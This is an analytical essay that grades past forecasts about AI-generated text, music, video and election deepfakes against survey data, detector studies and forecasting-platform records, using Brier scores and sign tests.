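Estimates are higher for new material. Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, classified about 35 percent of newly published English-language websites as AI-generated or AI-assisted by mid-2025. The marketing agency Graphite, in *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans*, estimated that 49.9 percent of new English articles were mainly AI-generated in the first quarter of 2026. The software company Ahrefs found AI content in 74 percent of 900,000 new pages in a 2025 study cited in *DeGenTWeb* (2026).

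| Study | What it counted | Date | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | All sampled English pages | July 2026 | 10% |
| Visokay and colleagues | All pages with at least 500 characters of text | August 2026 | 24% |
| Visokay and colleagues | The same, English-only pages | August 2026 | 33% |
| Pew Research Center | English pages dated after ChatGPT's release | July 2026 | 35% |
| Dolezal and colleagues | Newly published English websites | Mid-2025 | 35% |
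| Graphite | New English articles, mainly AI-generated | Early 2026 | 50% |
| Ahrefs | New pages with any AI content | 2025 | 74% |

Some of the spread comes from different definitions. A page on which AI polished a few paragraphs can count as AI content for Ahrefs but not for Graphite. Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026) notes that people also use AI for outlines, drafts and rewriting, so many articles have no single author.

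All of these studies count pages or articles, and AI's share can differ when words or visits are counted instead. On a hypothetical website with four AI-written pages of 300 words each and six human-written pages of 1,000 words each, AI wrote 40 percent of the pages but 17 percent of the words. Those AI pages might get only 5 percent of the visits.

AI's share of page views is probably lower than its share of pages, too. Visokay and colleagues ranked websites by how many important sites link to them. In August 2026 the AI share was 27.5 percent on the least connected sites, which include small businesses and personal pages, and 11.6 percent on the most connected, such as WordPress.org and the Internet Archive. A reader who followed links at random would spend about 30 percent of their time on the most connected sites, although these hold only about 4 percent of pages. Graphite reports that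 AI articles largely don't appear in Google or ChatGPT results, and suspects that they get less traffic. In *How Much of the Internet Is AI Slop?*, Stat Significant also expects that weighting by traffic would change Graphite's chart, and warns that Graphite sells AI-based search marketing.

The streaming service Deezer has measured both how much AI-generated music is uploaded and how much is played. According to its *AI music has surpassed 50% of new music uploads* (2026), it received nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day in June 2026, more than half of all uploads on peak days. These tracks accounted for 1 to 3 percent of streams, and as many as 85 percent of those streams were fraudulent in 2025. A prediction that most new music would be AI-made by 2026 could therefore be scored as correct, but a prediction that most of the music people hear would be AI-made would be clearly wrong.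 Deezer keeps these tracks out of its recommendations, so their small share of streams partly reflects its own policy.

### How detector errors change the figure

Detection software misses some AI text and flags some human text. If it catches a fraction s of AI pages and wrongly flags a fraction f of human ones, then

true share = (flagged share − f) ÷ (s − f)

Using the detector Open Pangram, Pew flagged 10 percent of pages as AI-written in July 2026, and about 1 percent in samples from before ChatGPT, when almost none can have been. In tests by Visokay and colleagues, Open Pangram caught about 72 percent of fully AI-generated English text. Correcting for false positives and missed pages gives an estimated AI-written share of (0.10 − 0.01) ÷ (0.72 − 0.01), or roughly 13 percent. The detector's success rate on other English test sets ranged from 66 to 100 percent, which would put the share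 between 9 and 14 percent.

That is still far below the 33 percent that Visokay and colleagues estimated for English-only pages a month later, from the same archive. They left out pages with very little text, and the two teams used different cut-off scores for calling a page AI-written. These differences may not explain the threefold gap, so the true share for English pages is less certain than either study's figure suggests.

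Uncorrected counts can be much less accurate than Pew's. When Visokay and colleagues ran Open Pangram on pages from before 2022, it flagged 4.5 percent of English-only pages and 28.5 percent of pages that mixed English with another language. They treated those flags as errors. The detector also caught only 36 percent of the AI writing in non-English test texts. At that rate, there are nearly three non-English AI pages for every one it correctly flags.

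Agreement between detectors can also sound more reassuring than it is. Pew Research Center compared Open Pangram with the developer's commercial model, and the two models agreed on 96 percent of pages. Because most pages are human-written, they would have agreed on about 90 percent by chance. Graphite's three detectors each missed less than 2 percent of test articles on average, but those articles were written entirely by AI, and Graphite did not test AI drafts that people had edited.

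### Scoring the 90 percent claim

Riparbelli's version is the easiest to score because it gives a share and a deadline without hedging. About 19 percent of pages contained AI text at the end of 2025, an estimate worked back from the August 2026 figure at the rate Visokay and colleagues measured. Ahrefs' count, the highest, is 74 percent, still well below the predicted 95. The prediction was wrong and much too bullish, but a researcher should find the 2020 original before entering it, since Riparbelli may have misremembered his wording.

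Europol's sentence is harder to fault because "as much as" and "may" allow almost any outcome, but it misled anyone who read it as a forecast of 90 percent. With less than a month of 2026 left, no measure of web text is close to that figure.

Schick's original claim about video should stay open, because its later deadline is in the autumn of 2027 and Riparbelli admits that the share is hard to measure. The result will depend mostly on what counts as "manipulated". Most new video may already qualify if the automatic clean-up that phones apply to footage is included, but the share must be far lower if AI has to generate the whole picture. In an UnHerd article that mentioned the 90 percent, Schick wrote that it was "no exaggeration" to expect almost everything online to be synthetic soon. A reader disagreed, and the prediction has not come true so far.

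The 2030 version also looks too high for text. The share of AI pages rose by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that. At the latest rate, it would reach about 59 percent by the end of 2030. Graphite's data suggest a lower limit, since the AI share of new articles has stayed near 50 percent for five quarters. The overall share can keep rising while the share of new articles stays flat, because the web as a whole takes time to catch up with the mix of new pages, and because most of the recent growth came from little-known sites that may not publish articles. But if half of new material is still written by humans, the total can't reach 90 percent.

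Forecasters' main error was about the speed of adoption. Software could write passable web pages by the end of 2022, and people used it where text was easy to produce and nobody stopped them. *Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) collects estimates that AI text made up about 40 percent of articles on Medium and Quora, over 5 percent of new English Wikipedia entries, and 2.5 percent of Reddit posts between January 2022 and July 2024. Reddit's moderators began restricting AI text soon after ChatGPT came out. A forecaster who considered only how easy text would be to produce had no reason to expect such differences between sites.

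### Deepfakes and the 2020 election

In June 2019 Adam Schiff, who chaired the intelligence committee of the US House of Representatives, warned that deepfakes could disrupt entire campaigns, including the presidential race. Others worried about a fake video of Kim Jong Un announcing a nuclear strike. Most of these warnings described what *could* happen, so they can't be scored as written. A checkable version is that a deepfake would change the winner of the 2020 presidential election, and there is no evidence that one did.

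Schick gave two reasons when Wiblin interviewed her five months after the vote: making a sophisticated fake video was still much harder than press reports suggested, and older forms of disinformation already worked so well that nobody needed one. The Election Integrity Partnership, a group of researchers who tracked false claims about the 2020 vote, documented many that required no AI, including stories about ballots and voting machines.

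These reasons imply different errors. If deepfakes were too difficult to make, the forecasters predicted the ability too early and could expect to be right once the tools improved. If liars didn't need deepfakes, better tools would make little difference. Schick expected the technical barrier to disappear, and predicted that by the end of the decade a YouTuber would be able to make what only Hollywood studios could make in 2021.

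By March 4, 2022, Ukrainian officials were warning that Russia might circulate a deepfake of President Zelenskyy surrendering. Less than two weeks later, hackers posted a video on a Ukrainian news site that showed him telling his soldiers to lay down their arms. Europol noted that nobody had yet confirmed that it was a deepfake. Officials were right that such a video might appear, but the army kept fighting.

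### The elections of 2024 and 2026

By 2024 anyone could clone a voice cheaply. In January that year, voters in New Hampshire received phone calls that imitated President Biden's voice and urged them not to vote in the primary. Regulators fined the consultant behind the calls $6 million. Biden still won the primary as a write-in candidate. A prediction that a deepfake would reach voters and force the authorities to respond was therefore right, but nobody has produced evidence to support a prediction that one would decide the election.

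Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, examined all 78 cases in WIRED magazine's database of political deepfakes from elections around the world in 2024. They found no intent to deceive in 39 of them, including some where campaigns had used AI for translation. They judged that a person could have cheaply made much the same content as the deceptive ones without AI, by hiring an impersonator or editing real footage. Schick's argument that liars didn't need deepfakes had held up even after deepfakes became easier to make.

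The study's database of reported cases misses fakes that people shared only in private messages, and counting fakes doesn't measure whether they changed any votes. To measure that, a researcher would have to know who saw each fake and how they would otherwise have voted. A judge scoring these predictions can therefore record, at most, that no deepfake is known to have changed the result.

Schick made a more accurate prediction in 2021, that politicians would start dismissing genuine recordings as fakes, and gave Donald Trump as her example. In August 2024 Trump falsely claimed that AI had created the crowd in a photograph of Kamala Harris's arrival at Detroit's airport. Many other pictures and videos showed the same crowd, which limited the damage. The prediction was right about politicians' behaviour, but the larger fear, that a society would lose any agreed set of facts, can't be scored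 because it has no threshold.

The entry for the US midterms of November 3, 2026 should stay open because only a month has passed, and video tools have improved too much to safely assume that the 2024 findings still apply. For 2020, forecasters overestimated both what the technology could do and how much deceivers needed it. For 2024, the technology was capable enough, but forecasters misjudged how people would respond. They assumed that a convincing fake would be persuasive and that liars needed one.

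### "Art is dead"

In 2022 Jason Allen won first prize for digital art at the Colorado State Fair with a picture he made with the image generator Midjourney. "Art is dead, dude," he told The New York Times. "It's over. A.I. won. Humans lost." The remark has no deadline, and it was plainly false as a description of art at the time. The winning picture itself took a lot of human work; Allen later told the US Copyright Office that he had entered at least 624 prompts to make it.

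The September 2022 claim that image generators would replace illustrators needs a default deadline and a threshold before a researcher can score it as a forecast. It could mean that paid commissions for illustrators would fall by at least 90 percent by September 2027. The opposite claim, that image generators were a fad, also needs a threshold. It could mean that fewer people would use generative AI at the end of 2025 than at the end of 2022.

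The claim that generative AI as a whole was a fad is wrong. About half of American adults now use chatbots and 24 percent use them daily, according to Pew Research Center. The AI-generated music uploaded to Deezer and the growth of AI text on the web also count against the claim. People who called the tools a fad underestimated adoption, though they may have been right that many of the early pictures were a novelty.

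The best early evidence on commissions comes from freelance marketplaces, where each job leaves a dated record. Ozge Demirci, Jonas Hannane and Xinrong Zhu, in *Who Is AI Replacing?*, analysed more than a million job posts on one large platform from July 2021 to July 2023. They compared kinds of work that AI could take over with kinds that needed more manual effort, before and after the tools came out. Suppose, with invented numbers, that image posts fell by 25 percent while the comparison posts fell by 10 percent. The relative fall would be

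1 − (0.75 ÷ 0.90) ≈ 17%

They reported an actual effect of the same size for image creation. For writing and coding, the relative fall was 21 percent within eight months of ChatGPT's release.

Losing a sixth of the market in about a year is serious for anyone who lives on small commissions, and "it's just a fad" was poor advice for them, but the loss is far from the end of a profession. These platforms mostly handle small, standard jobs, so the result may overstate the effect on illustrators with an established style or a staff position. But the data end in July 2023, before image generators could reliably spell or follow complicated captions, so they don't show how much work was left in December 2026.

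Xiang Hui, Oren Reshef and Luofeng Zhou followed individual freelancers instead of job posts. After ChatGPT came out, those in the most affected occupations, such as copy-editing, got about 2 percent fewer jobs a month and earned about 5 percent less than freelancers in other fields. A strong record of past work did not protect them. The effect looks smaller than in the other study partly because the number of job posts drops as soon as clients stop posting, while freelancers can make up for some lost clients by bidding for other work.

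The available figures for journalism measure AI use in published text rather than how many reporters lost work, and a newspaper can cut staff without publishing any AI text. Visokay and colleagues cite an audit of 186,000 articles from 1,500 American newspapers in the summer of 2025, which detected AI use in roughly 9 percent of the articles, mostly at small local outlets. That share is far lower than on the web at large.

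A study for CISAC, which represents authors' societies, estimated that nearly 25 percent of music creators' revenues would be at risk by 2028, or as much as €4 billion. Researchers can check this forecast later, but revenue at risk will not necessarily be lost. Deezer, which took part in the study, reports a minimal effect on royalties from its own service.

Audience reactions have made the outcome harder to predict. In a survey that Deezer commissioned in 2025, 97 percent of people failed to tell AI songs from a human one in a three-song test. If passing meant labelling all three correctly, one in eight people would have passed by guessing, so people must have systematically mistaken AI music for human music. Yet 52 percent of respondents wanted fully AI-generated songs kept out of the main charts. Michigan Public's *AI music is flooding streaming platforms* (2026) reports that interest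 in AI music fell between May and November as some listeners turned against it.

Allen was roughly right about what AI could do, since a machine-made picture could already win a prize. He was wrong to assume that clients would stop paying people as soon as AI reached that level. Some clients did switch within months, which the "fad" camp had not expected. Others still want a named artist or someone to take responsibility for the result, and the quality of the pictures doesn't show how many of them will keep paying for that.

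## Surveys of AI researchers and the record of forecasting platforms

Marcus, Friedberg and Allen each chose what to predict and how to word it, which makes their errors hard to compare. In four surveys between 2016 and 2023, AI researchers answered a common list of questions, including when software would be able to write a high-school essay, a Top 40 song or a bestselling novel. The first two surveys came before GPT-3, and many of the dates researchers gave in them have now passed.

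### Who answered, and what "feasible" meant

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) describes the 2016 survey. AI Impacts, a research project on the timing and effects of advanced AI, repeated it in 2022 and 2023. The results are in *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (AI Impacts, 2022) and *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024). A different team ran the 2019 survey, and *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) reports its results. All four surveys were sent to people who had recently published at leading machine-learning conferences.

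| Survey | Researchers contacted | Replies | Standard for a milestone |
|---|---|---|---|
| May–June 2016 | 1,634, from two conferences | 352 (21%) | Feasible |
| September 2019–March 2020 | 2,652, from the same two | 524 (20%), of which 296 entered the forecasts | Achieved and made public |
| June–August 2022 | About 4,271, from the same two | 738 (17%) | Feasible |
| October 2023 | 18,459, from five conferences and a journal | 2,778 (15%) | Feasible |

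The 2016 survey defined a task as "feasible" if one of the best-funded laboratories could do it within a year, whether or not it chose to. Such pure capability predictions are hard to resolve because outsiders can't see what a laboratory could do but hasn't tried. Zhang and colleagues therefore asked when a milestone would be achieved and made public. This stricter standard should have produced later dates, but respondents in 2019 gave earlier dates than those in 2016 for 13 of the 18 milestones that both surveys covered, which suggests that opinion really had shifted.

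Each date comes from far fewer people than the totals suggest, because each person answered questions about only a few tasks. In 2016, 42 people considered the school essay and 27 considered the bestseller. By 2023, each task had about 250 answers. Researchers in industry were only 61 percent as likely to reply to the 2023 survey as the average person contacted, which matters because they were the most likely to know about unreleased systems.

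### How the wording moved the answers

Researchers received each question in one of two forms. Some saw three probabilities (10, 50 and 90 percent) and said how many years it would take to reach each one. The others saw three dates and gave a probability for each. The form of the question would not change the forecast of someone with settled expectations.

The 2016 answers about the school essay differed widely between researchers who named years and those who gave probabilities. The 20 who named years gave a median of seven years, or 2023, for an even chance. The 22 who gave probabilities put the chance at 25 percent within ten years and 50 percent within twenty, or by 2036. The gap was similar for the Top 40 song. Researchers who named years expected an even chance after ten years, while those who gave probabilities put the chance within ten years at about 28 percent.

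The difference between the two forms isn't always in that direction. Levermore (2023), in *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”*, compared them for ten tasks and found that asking for probabilities led to later forecasts for five, earlier ones for two and the same ones for three. In the 2019 survey, people asked for probabilities gave AI a 50 percent chance of being able to write a history essay after five years, while the others said ten. Zhang and colleagues had asked about dates one, five and ten years away, whereas the 2016 survey had asked about ten, twenty and fifty. Perhaps people spread their probabilities across whatever dates they see.

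Wording had its largest effect on a question about AI in general. In 2016 the combined forecast gave an even chance that machines could do every *task* better and more cheaply than people by 2061, but every *occupation* only by 2138. In 2023 the dates were 2047 and 2116, still 69 years apart. The choice between two nearly equivalent questions therefore changed the forecast far more than seven years of progress, which brought the task date forward by only 14 years.

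### The media milestones

The 2016, 2022 and 2023 surveys shared 32 tasks, six of which relate to generated text and music. Two of the six involve open questions. One is to answer, better than an expert, factual questions that a web search could settle but that need some explanation, such as why the lights dim when the microwave is on. The other is to give good answers to questions that have no definite answer, such as whether the thylacine is extinct.

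The table gives the date by which the researchers saw an even chance of success. Scott Alexander, the blogger who won the bet on image generators, reported the medians in the first and last columns, which cover only the people who named years. The second column combines answers to both forms of the question.

| Milestone | 2016, people who named years | 2016, both forms combined | 2019 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
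| High-school history essay with high grades | 2023 | 2026 | About 2029 (college essay) | 2025 |
| Open-ended factual questions | 2026 | 2026 | Not asked | 2027 |
| Questions with no definite answer | 2026 | 2026 | Not asked | 2032 |
| Top 40 song | 2026 | 2027 | About 2025 | 2029 |
| Song that listeners can't tell from a new one by Taylor Swift | 2026 | 2027 | Not asked | 2027 |
| New York Times bestseller | 2046 | 2049 | 2034 | 2032 |

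In the 2019 survey, the essay had to be ten pages long and good enough for a college class, so its later predicted date doesn't mean that researchers had become more pessimistic about AI writing school essays. The song and novel in that survey had to actually reach the charts, while in the other surveys they only had to be "good enough" to do so.

In 2023, almost a year after ChatGPT's release, researchers expected AI to be able to imitate a popular musician by 2028 at the latest. Among those who named years, the expected date for the bestseller was about six years earlier than in the 2022 survey. The expected dates for the essay and the two songs were also earlier, but those differences could be due to chance.

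None of these surveys included a question about when software would draw a picture from a caption or make a film. The closest task was to watch a short video of a place, such as a walk through a house, and produce a realistic video of it from another angle. The seven tasks AI Impacts added in 2023 were about programming, research, mathematics and electrical wiring. The surveys therefore can't show whether AI researchers anticipated DALL-E 2 or Sora.

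### Three dates for one bestseller

Reports of the 2016 survey give three different dates for an AI-written bestseller, all from the same 27 people. The simplest, 2046, comes from the 15 who said how many years it would take to reach a 50 percent chance. Their median answer was 30 years.

To include the other twelve, who had given probabilities, the 2016 survey fitted a smooth curve to each person's three answers, showing how that person's probability rose over time. It then averaged all the curves year by year. The average reached 50 percent after 33 years, in 2049.

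Zhang and colleagues combined the same curves differently so that they could compare them with their own survey. Two numbers describe each curve, one for its shape and one for how far it stretches into the future. They took the median of each number across the group and used the two medians to draw one curve, which reached 50 percent in 2059. This method gives less influence to people with extreme views.

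The choice of method affects how much researchers seem to have changed their minds before GPT-3. Zhang and colleagues reported a fall of 25 years, from 2059 to 2034. The median among people who named years fell by only 12, from 2046 to 2034. Both comparisons are legitimate, but subtracting a date produced by one method from a date produced by the other gives a meaningless number.

### Levermore's score for the 2016 survey

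In February 2023, six and a half years after the survey, Levermore decided which of the 32 tasks had become feasible and computed a Brier score for the 2016 forecasts. He assumed that laboratories would publicly achieve a task within a year of being able to, so he scored the probabilities that tasks would become feasible within five and a half years. He counted ten tasks as feasible, when the researchers had expected about nine. The ten included both kinds of open question, but not the essay, the songs or the bestseller.

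Two versions of this analysis are online with the same date. One gives a Brier score of 0.21 and Levermore's other version gives 0.19, with no explanation for the difference. The published forecasts and verdicts are enough to check the result. Levermore rounded each forecast down to the nearest probability in the survey, or up to 10 percent if it was lower. That leaves 24 tasks at 10 percent, of which six happened, seven tasks at 50 percent, and one at 90 percent, which happened:

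(6 × 0.81 + 18 × 0.01 + 7 × 0.25 + 1 × 0.01) ÷ 32 ≈ 0.21

If one of those six successes were marked as a failure, the score would be 0.19. One doubtful decision is therefore enough to produce the second figure, though it may not be the real reason for it. Marking the essay as met would instead raise the score to 0.24, only slightly better than answering 50 percent to every question.

Levermore also tested whether the researchers' predictions were systematically too early or too late. Lengthening every predicted waiting time by half worsened the score to about 0.27, and shortening them in the same proportion worsened it to between 0.26 and 0.29, depending on the version. He concluded that the researchers had judged the overall pace fairly well, but that AI had moved faster than they expected in text and coding and slower in games and robotics.

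The evidence that the researchers knew *which* tasks would come first is weaker. Levermore shuffled the forecasts among the tasks at random and got 0.31, much worse than the real score. But this baseline is easy to beat because shuffling puts confident forecasts on the wrong tasks. A harder baseline gives all 32 tasks the same 28 percent chance, which matches the nine successes the researchers expected, and it scores 0.22. On Levermore's verdicts, the researchers' knowledge of particular tasks improved their score by between almost nothing and 0.03.

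### Alexander's two tables

In *Through a Glass Darkly*, a June 2023 article in the magazine Asterisk, Alexander was much more impressed by the 2016 survey. He judged that AI had met the essay milestone in 2023, exactly the year of the median forecast, and called the survey's accuracy "mind-boggling". He counted six milestones that came earlier than forecast and six later, though the dates in his table seem to show seven late ones.

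Alexander and Levermore may disagree about the essay largely because of timing, and both verdicts could have been right when they were made. GPT-4, which got an A on Caplan's economics midterm, came out after Levermore's cut-off and before Alexander's article.

The exact hit depends on which forecast is used. The 2023 date comes from the 20 people who named years, while the other 22 gave answers that point to 2036. The combined forecast in the original paper was 2026. Alexander's figures are accurate, but if he had used 2026 or 2036, he would have concluded that the researchers' forecast was three or thirteen years too late.

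Alexander then graded the 2022 survey and reached the opposite conclusion. Nine milestones had come earlier than the researchers forecast, and none had come late or on time. Eight of the nine had arrived before the date by which the researchers gave them a 10 percent chance of happening.

His two tables give different verdicts on two milestones. The table for 2016 marks the video from a new angle as met in 2021 and the transcription of speech in varied accents as met in 2022, which matches Levermore's verdicts. The table for 2022 marks both as unmet. Applying either pair of verdicts to both surveys changes the counts.

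| Forecasts | If AI had met both tasks | If it had met neither |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 survey | 6 early, 7 late | 4 early, 7 late |
| 2022 survey | 11 early, none late | 9 early, none late |

If neither counts, the 2016 researchers look somewhat too bullish instead of "just right". The 2022 researchers look too bearish either way.

But "none late" was the only possible result in June 2023, because the earliest median date in the 2022 survey was 2024, for beating the best human players of the video game Angry Birds. Grading this early strongly biases the result, since it can show that a forecast was too pessimistic but not that it was too optimistic.

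The eight tasks achieved before their 10 percent date are better evidence, because a calibrated group should see only about three of 32 achieved that early, however long the judge waits. But three of the nine early milestones had been met before the survey began. For example, a program beat champion poker players in 2019, and the researchers expected this in 2027. Some of them may have assumed that a question about the future couldn't be about something already done, and so read it more strictly. Without those three milestones, at least five of 29 tasks were achieved before their 10 percent date. A calibrated group would see that many or more about 16 percent of the time if the tasks were independent. They were far from independent, because Alexander's judges credited ChatGPT with meeting five milestones at once.

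The 2022 researchers' forecasts still look bad in light of ChatGPT. Alexander notes that their median waiting times for those five milestones were four, five, five, nine and ten years, and that the right answer was about three months. By the survey's own definition the right answer was zero, because OpenAI had finished training the underlying model early that year and a leading laboratory could plainly have produced such a system within twelve months. The researchers' largest error among the media milestones was their ten-year estimate for good answers to questions with no definite answer.

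### Regrading the media milestones in December 2026

The 2016 forecasts are now much easier to grade than they were in 2023, because ten years have passed since the survey. The median dates for all the media tasks except writing a bestseller have arrived. A judge can also score the probabilities that some respondents gave for "within ten years", which Levermore had to leave out.

The essay question is the easiest to judge. GPT-4's exam results and the spread of AI essays through universities leave little doubt that software can earn high grades for a school essay. The question also required the essay to pass plagiarism detectors, which in 2016 meant programs that look for copied passages. Including today's AI detectors would make the judgment harder, but it would add a condition that wasn't in the question the researchers answered.

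2022 looks generous as the date for the milestone on open factual questions, though both graders agreed on it. The milestone requires software to find answers on the internet that are better than an expert's. ChatGPT couldn't search the web when it was released and often invented facts. AI has surely met the milestone by now. 2022 seems fair for questions with no definite answer, because those require only "good" answers.

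The table uses the dates from researchers who named years in 2016, and assumes that their probability rose steadily between those dates.

| Milestone | Chance by December 5, 2026 | Verdict | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| School essay | 68% | Met, 2023 | 0.11 |
| Open-ended factual questions | 54% | Met, 2022 at the earliest | 0.21 |
| Questions with no definite answer | 53% | Met, 2022 | 0.22 |
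| Top 40 song | 52% | Open | 0.23 if met, 0.27 if not |
| Taylor Swift-like song | 52% | Open | 0.23 if met, 0.27 if not |
| Bestseller | 11% | Open | 0.79 if met, 0.01 if not |

The average score is 0.17 or 0.18 if AI still can't write a bestseller and about 0.30 if it can. The verdicts on the songs hardly affect the score, because the researchers had given the songs almost even odds.

The form of the question matters more than most of the verdicts. Researchers who gave probabilities put the essay's chance within ten years at 25 percent, which was far too low and scores 0.56 instead of 0.11. Colleagues who differed only in which version of the question they received were almost exactly right.

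The 2016 median forecasts had the right date for the essay and were about four years too late for each kind of open question. The median dates for the two song milestones passed in mid-2026, so if neither is feasible yet, those forecasts were at least half a year too early. The average signed error across the five milestones would then be at most +1.4 years, where a positive error means the forecast was too late, and it would fall by 0.4 years for every further year in which neither song milestone is feasible. The early graders saw only the milestones that AI had reached early or on time.

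Most of the 2022 survey still can't be graded by deadline. Only six of its 32 median dates have passed, and the essay forecast is the only one of those six about generated media. Its predicted date was two years too late. The researchers also gave AI less than an even chance of answering either kind of open question by December 2026, so both forecasts were on the wrong side of 50%. The errors for these two forecasts are about +5 and +10 years, but they should stay out of the average until 2027 and 2032, respectively.

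### Whether an AI song has met the Top 40 wording

The 2016 and 2022 surveys required a song "good enough to reach the US Top 40", delivered as a complete audio file. The literal wording does not require any AI song to enter a chart. Deezer's listening test, which nearly everyone failed, makes it plausible that software can match the sound of commercial pop. But sounding professional is not enough to meet the requirement, because most competent commercial songs never reach the Top 40.

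The 2019 wording is stricter and easier to check because the song has to reach the chart. A song would have to meet three conditions. It must reach the "US Top 40", which most naturally means the first forty places on Billboard's main singles chart, the Hot 100, so success on a genre or download chart wouldn't count. Software must have produced the complete recording, which rules out a human production with an AI voice. And the makers must have said so, or there must be other good evidence, since musicians have the same reasons as novelists to keep quiet about using AI. The milestone should stay open until the chart's history has been checked against all three conditions. If no song had qualified by the end of 2025, the 2019 median was too early, though perhaps only slightly.

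Chart success also depends on how listeners and streaming services treat AI music, so a researcher whose 2019 forecast was right about the music itself could still lose points.

The Taylor Swift milestone doesn't depend on chart performance, but it requires experienced listeners to hear an imitation alongside a genuine new song and fail to tell them apart. Deezer tested ordinary listeners on songs in general, and a fan who knows a singer's phrasing and lyrical habits is much harder to fool. Deezer's result therefore makes success more likely but doesn't establish it.

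The bestseller question has the same split between quality and sales. Under the 2016 wording, a novel can be good enough for the list and still not sell, so the lack of an acknowledged AI-written bestseller doesn't show whether the milestone was met. Because the forecast was only 11 percent, the judgment on this question affects the researchers' score far more than the two songs together.

### How accurate Metaculus has been about AI

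Metaculus members choose which questions to answer, see one another's forecasts and can update them at any time, so they have several advantages over researchers filling in a single questionnaire. Alexander reports an analysis by the forecaster Vasco Grilo of 1,373 yes-or-no questions on the site, 56 of which were about AI. Grilo compared the forecasts with Laplace's rule of succession, which estimates the chance of an event from how often it has happened before:

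(times it happened + 1) ÷ (opportunities + 2)

For example, if something has not happened in the past eight years, the rule gives it a one in ten chance of happening next year.

Metaculus beat the rule by 1.25 points on all questions and by 0.88 on those about AI. The second margin is 70 percent of the first, though Alexander describes it as about half. The forecasts were useful in both cases, but somewhat less so for AI. As Alexander points out, that doesn't prove AI is harder to predict, because Metaculus may ask harder questions about AI than about other topics.

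A 2023 analysis of 111 Metaculus questions about AI progress, 69 of which had resolved, found that members had underestimated how fast AI would improve on benchmarks, the standard tests that researchers use to compare systems. They had overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of publications. Calling them too bullish or too bearish overall would hide this difference. A member who had correctly predicted the growth in computing power might still have underestimated what developers would do with it.

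Metaculus members also changed their minds much more than the surveyed researchers. Alexander follows the easier of the site's two main questions on general AI, which requires one system to pass a college admissions test, interpret ambiguous sentences, play video games and hold a convincing conversation. The forecast began at 2055 and fell to 2033 after GPT-3. It then rose by about 15 years for no obvious reason and dropped sharply in April 2022. Most commenters attributed that drop to PaLM, a large Google language model whose performance confirmed that more computing power kept producing better results. ChatGPT and GPT-4 hardly changed the forecast.

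The AI Impacts survey opened two months after that drop, and its combined forecast for machines that could do every task was 2060, one year earlier than the 2016 forecast. The two groups were answering different questions, and neither forecast can be scored yet. But in the spring the Metaculus members had reacted to research papers that seem to have made little difference to most of the researchers, who were then surprised by ChatGPT in the autumn. It isn't clear that the members' reaction was skilful, because if their 2023 estimate is right, their 2020 estimate was about 25 years too late.

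These results are of little use for judging predictions about generated media. AI questions make up only 4 percent of Grilo's set, and the one Alexander quotes is about whether Google would give outside programmers access to a language model by April, which is a business decision. Questions about benchmark scores, computing power and publication counts also have little to do with novels and films. The site's questions on AI bestsellers, two-minute videos and films are more relevant, but there are only a handful and most are still open, so they can't yet support a separate accuracy figure.

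## Which groups were too early and which too late

In 2022, AI researchers predicted that software would write a good school essay two years later than it did. On the most natural reading of their question, Metaculus members expected a realistic two-minute AI-generated video at least a year too early. The two groups were predicting different things at different times, so the difference in their errors may have nothing to do with who they were.

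### Matching the questions, dates and methods

A fair comparison needs people from each group who answered the same question at about the same time, because the date of a forecast can matter more than the forecaster's profession. *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) reports that Google's Minerva model raised the best score on MATH, a set of mathematics competition problems, from 7 to 50 percent in July 2022. Anyone who forecast MATH scores that June was at a large disadvantage to someone who forecast them in August.

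Forecasts about AI-generated media are also hard to compare across groups when they were made at different times. Researchers who named years for an AI-written bestseller gave dates about six years earlier in the October 2023 survey than in the mid-2022 survey. If a scorer compared the 2022 researchers with columnists writing in late 2023, the columnists would look much more bullish, but the release of ChatGPT between those dates might explain most of the difference.

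The scorer also has to combine each group's forecasts in the same way. Superforecasters are often said to have beaten American intelligence analysts by 30 percent. *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (technicalities, Misha_Yagudin and Arb, 2022) traces this claim to a study that compared the analysts' internal prediction market with the best of some twenty formulas for pooling volunteers' forecasts. That formula gave more weight to people with good records and pushed the combined forecast towards 0 or 100 percent. When the volunteers traded on a prediction market, as the analysts did, the two groups were about equally accurate, and a plain average of the volunteers' forecasts did notably worse than the analysts. At least part of the 30 percent was therefore due to the formula. The volunteers also weren't all superforecasters. Good Judgment, the company behind the superforecasters,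 conceded in *Comparing Superforecasting and the Intelligence Community* that it has no data on whether any individual superforecaster beat any individual analyst in that study.

Each independent source should count once, so everyone who repeated Europol's 90 percent figure counts as a single source. Surveys come closer to being independent. Alexander reports that only 45 of the roughly 740 researchers who replied in 2022 had also replied in 2016, but researchers who read the same papers and attend the same conferences will still share many mistakes.

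### The sign test

Suppose a researcher has 15 predicted dates from one group, all of them now gradable, and 12 were too bearish. If the group had no lean, each error would be equally likely to fall on either side, like a coin toss. The chance of 12 or more heads in 15 tosses is

(455 + 105 + 15 + 1) ÷ 2¹⁵ = 576 ÷ 32,768 ≈ 0.018

The numbers in the bracket are the numbers of ways to get exactly 12, 13, 14 and 15 heads. The researcher doubles the figure to about 0.035 because an equally lopsided result in the bullish direction would have been just as striking. In this method, called a two-sided sign test, a figure below 0.05 usually counts as reasonable evidence of a lean.

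That calculation assumes 15 independent predictions. If they come from five people who made three each, perhaps four people were too bearish every time and the fifth was too bullish every time. Counting people instead of predictions gives four out of five, and the probability becomes

2 × (5 + 1) ÷ 2⁵ = 0.375

That result is unremarkable. Even if all five people had erred in the same direction, the p-value would be 0.0625, so a group of five can never pass the test. Six people erring in the same direction would just pass, at 0.031. Counting each person only once may be a little too strict, because someone can doubt AI novels and AI video for different reasons. But a person's general attitude to AI probably affects everything they predict.

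Predictions about the same milestone aren't independent either, so the collection needs a range of milestones as well as a range of people.

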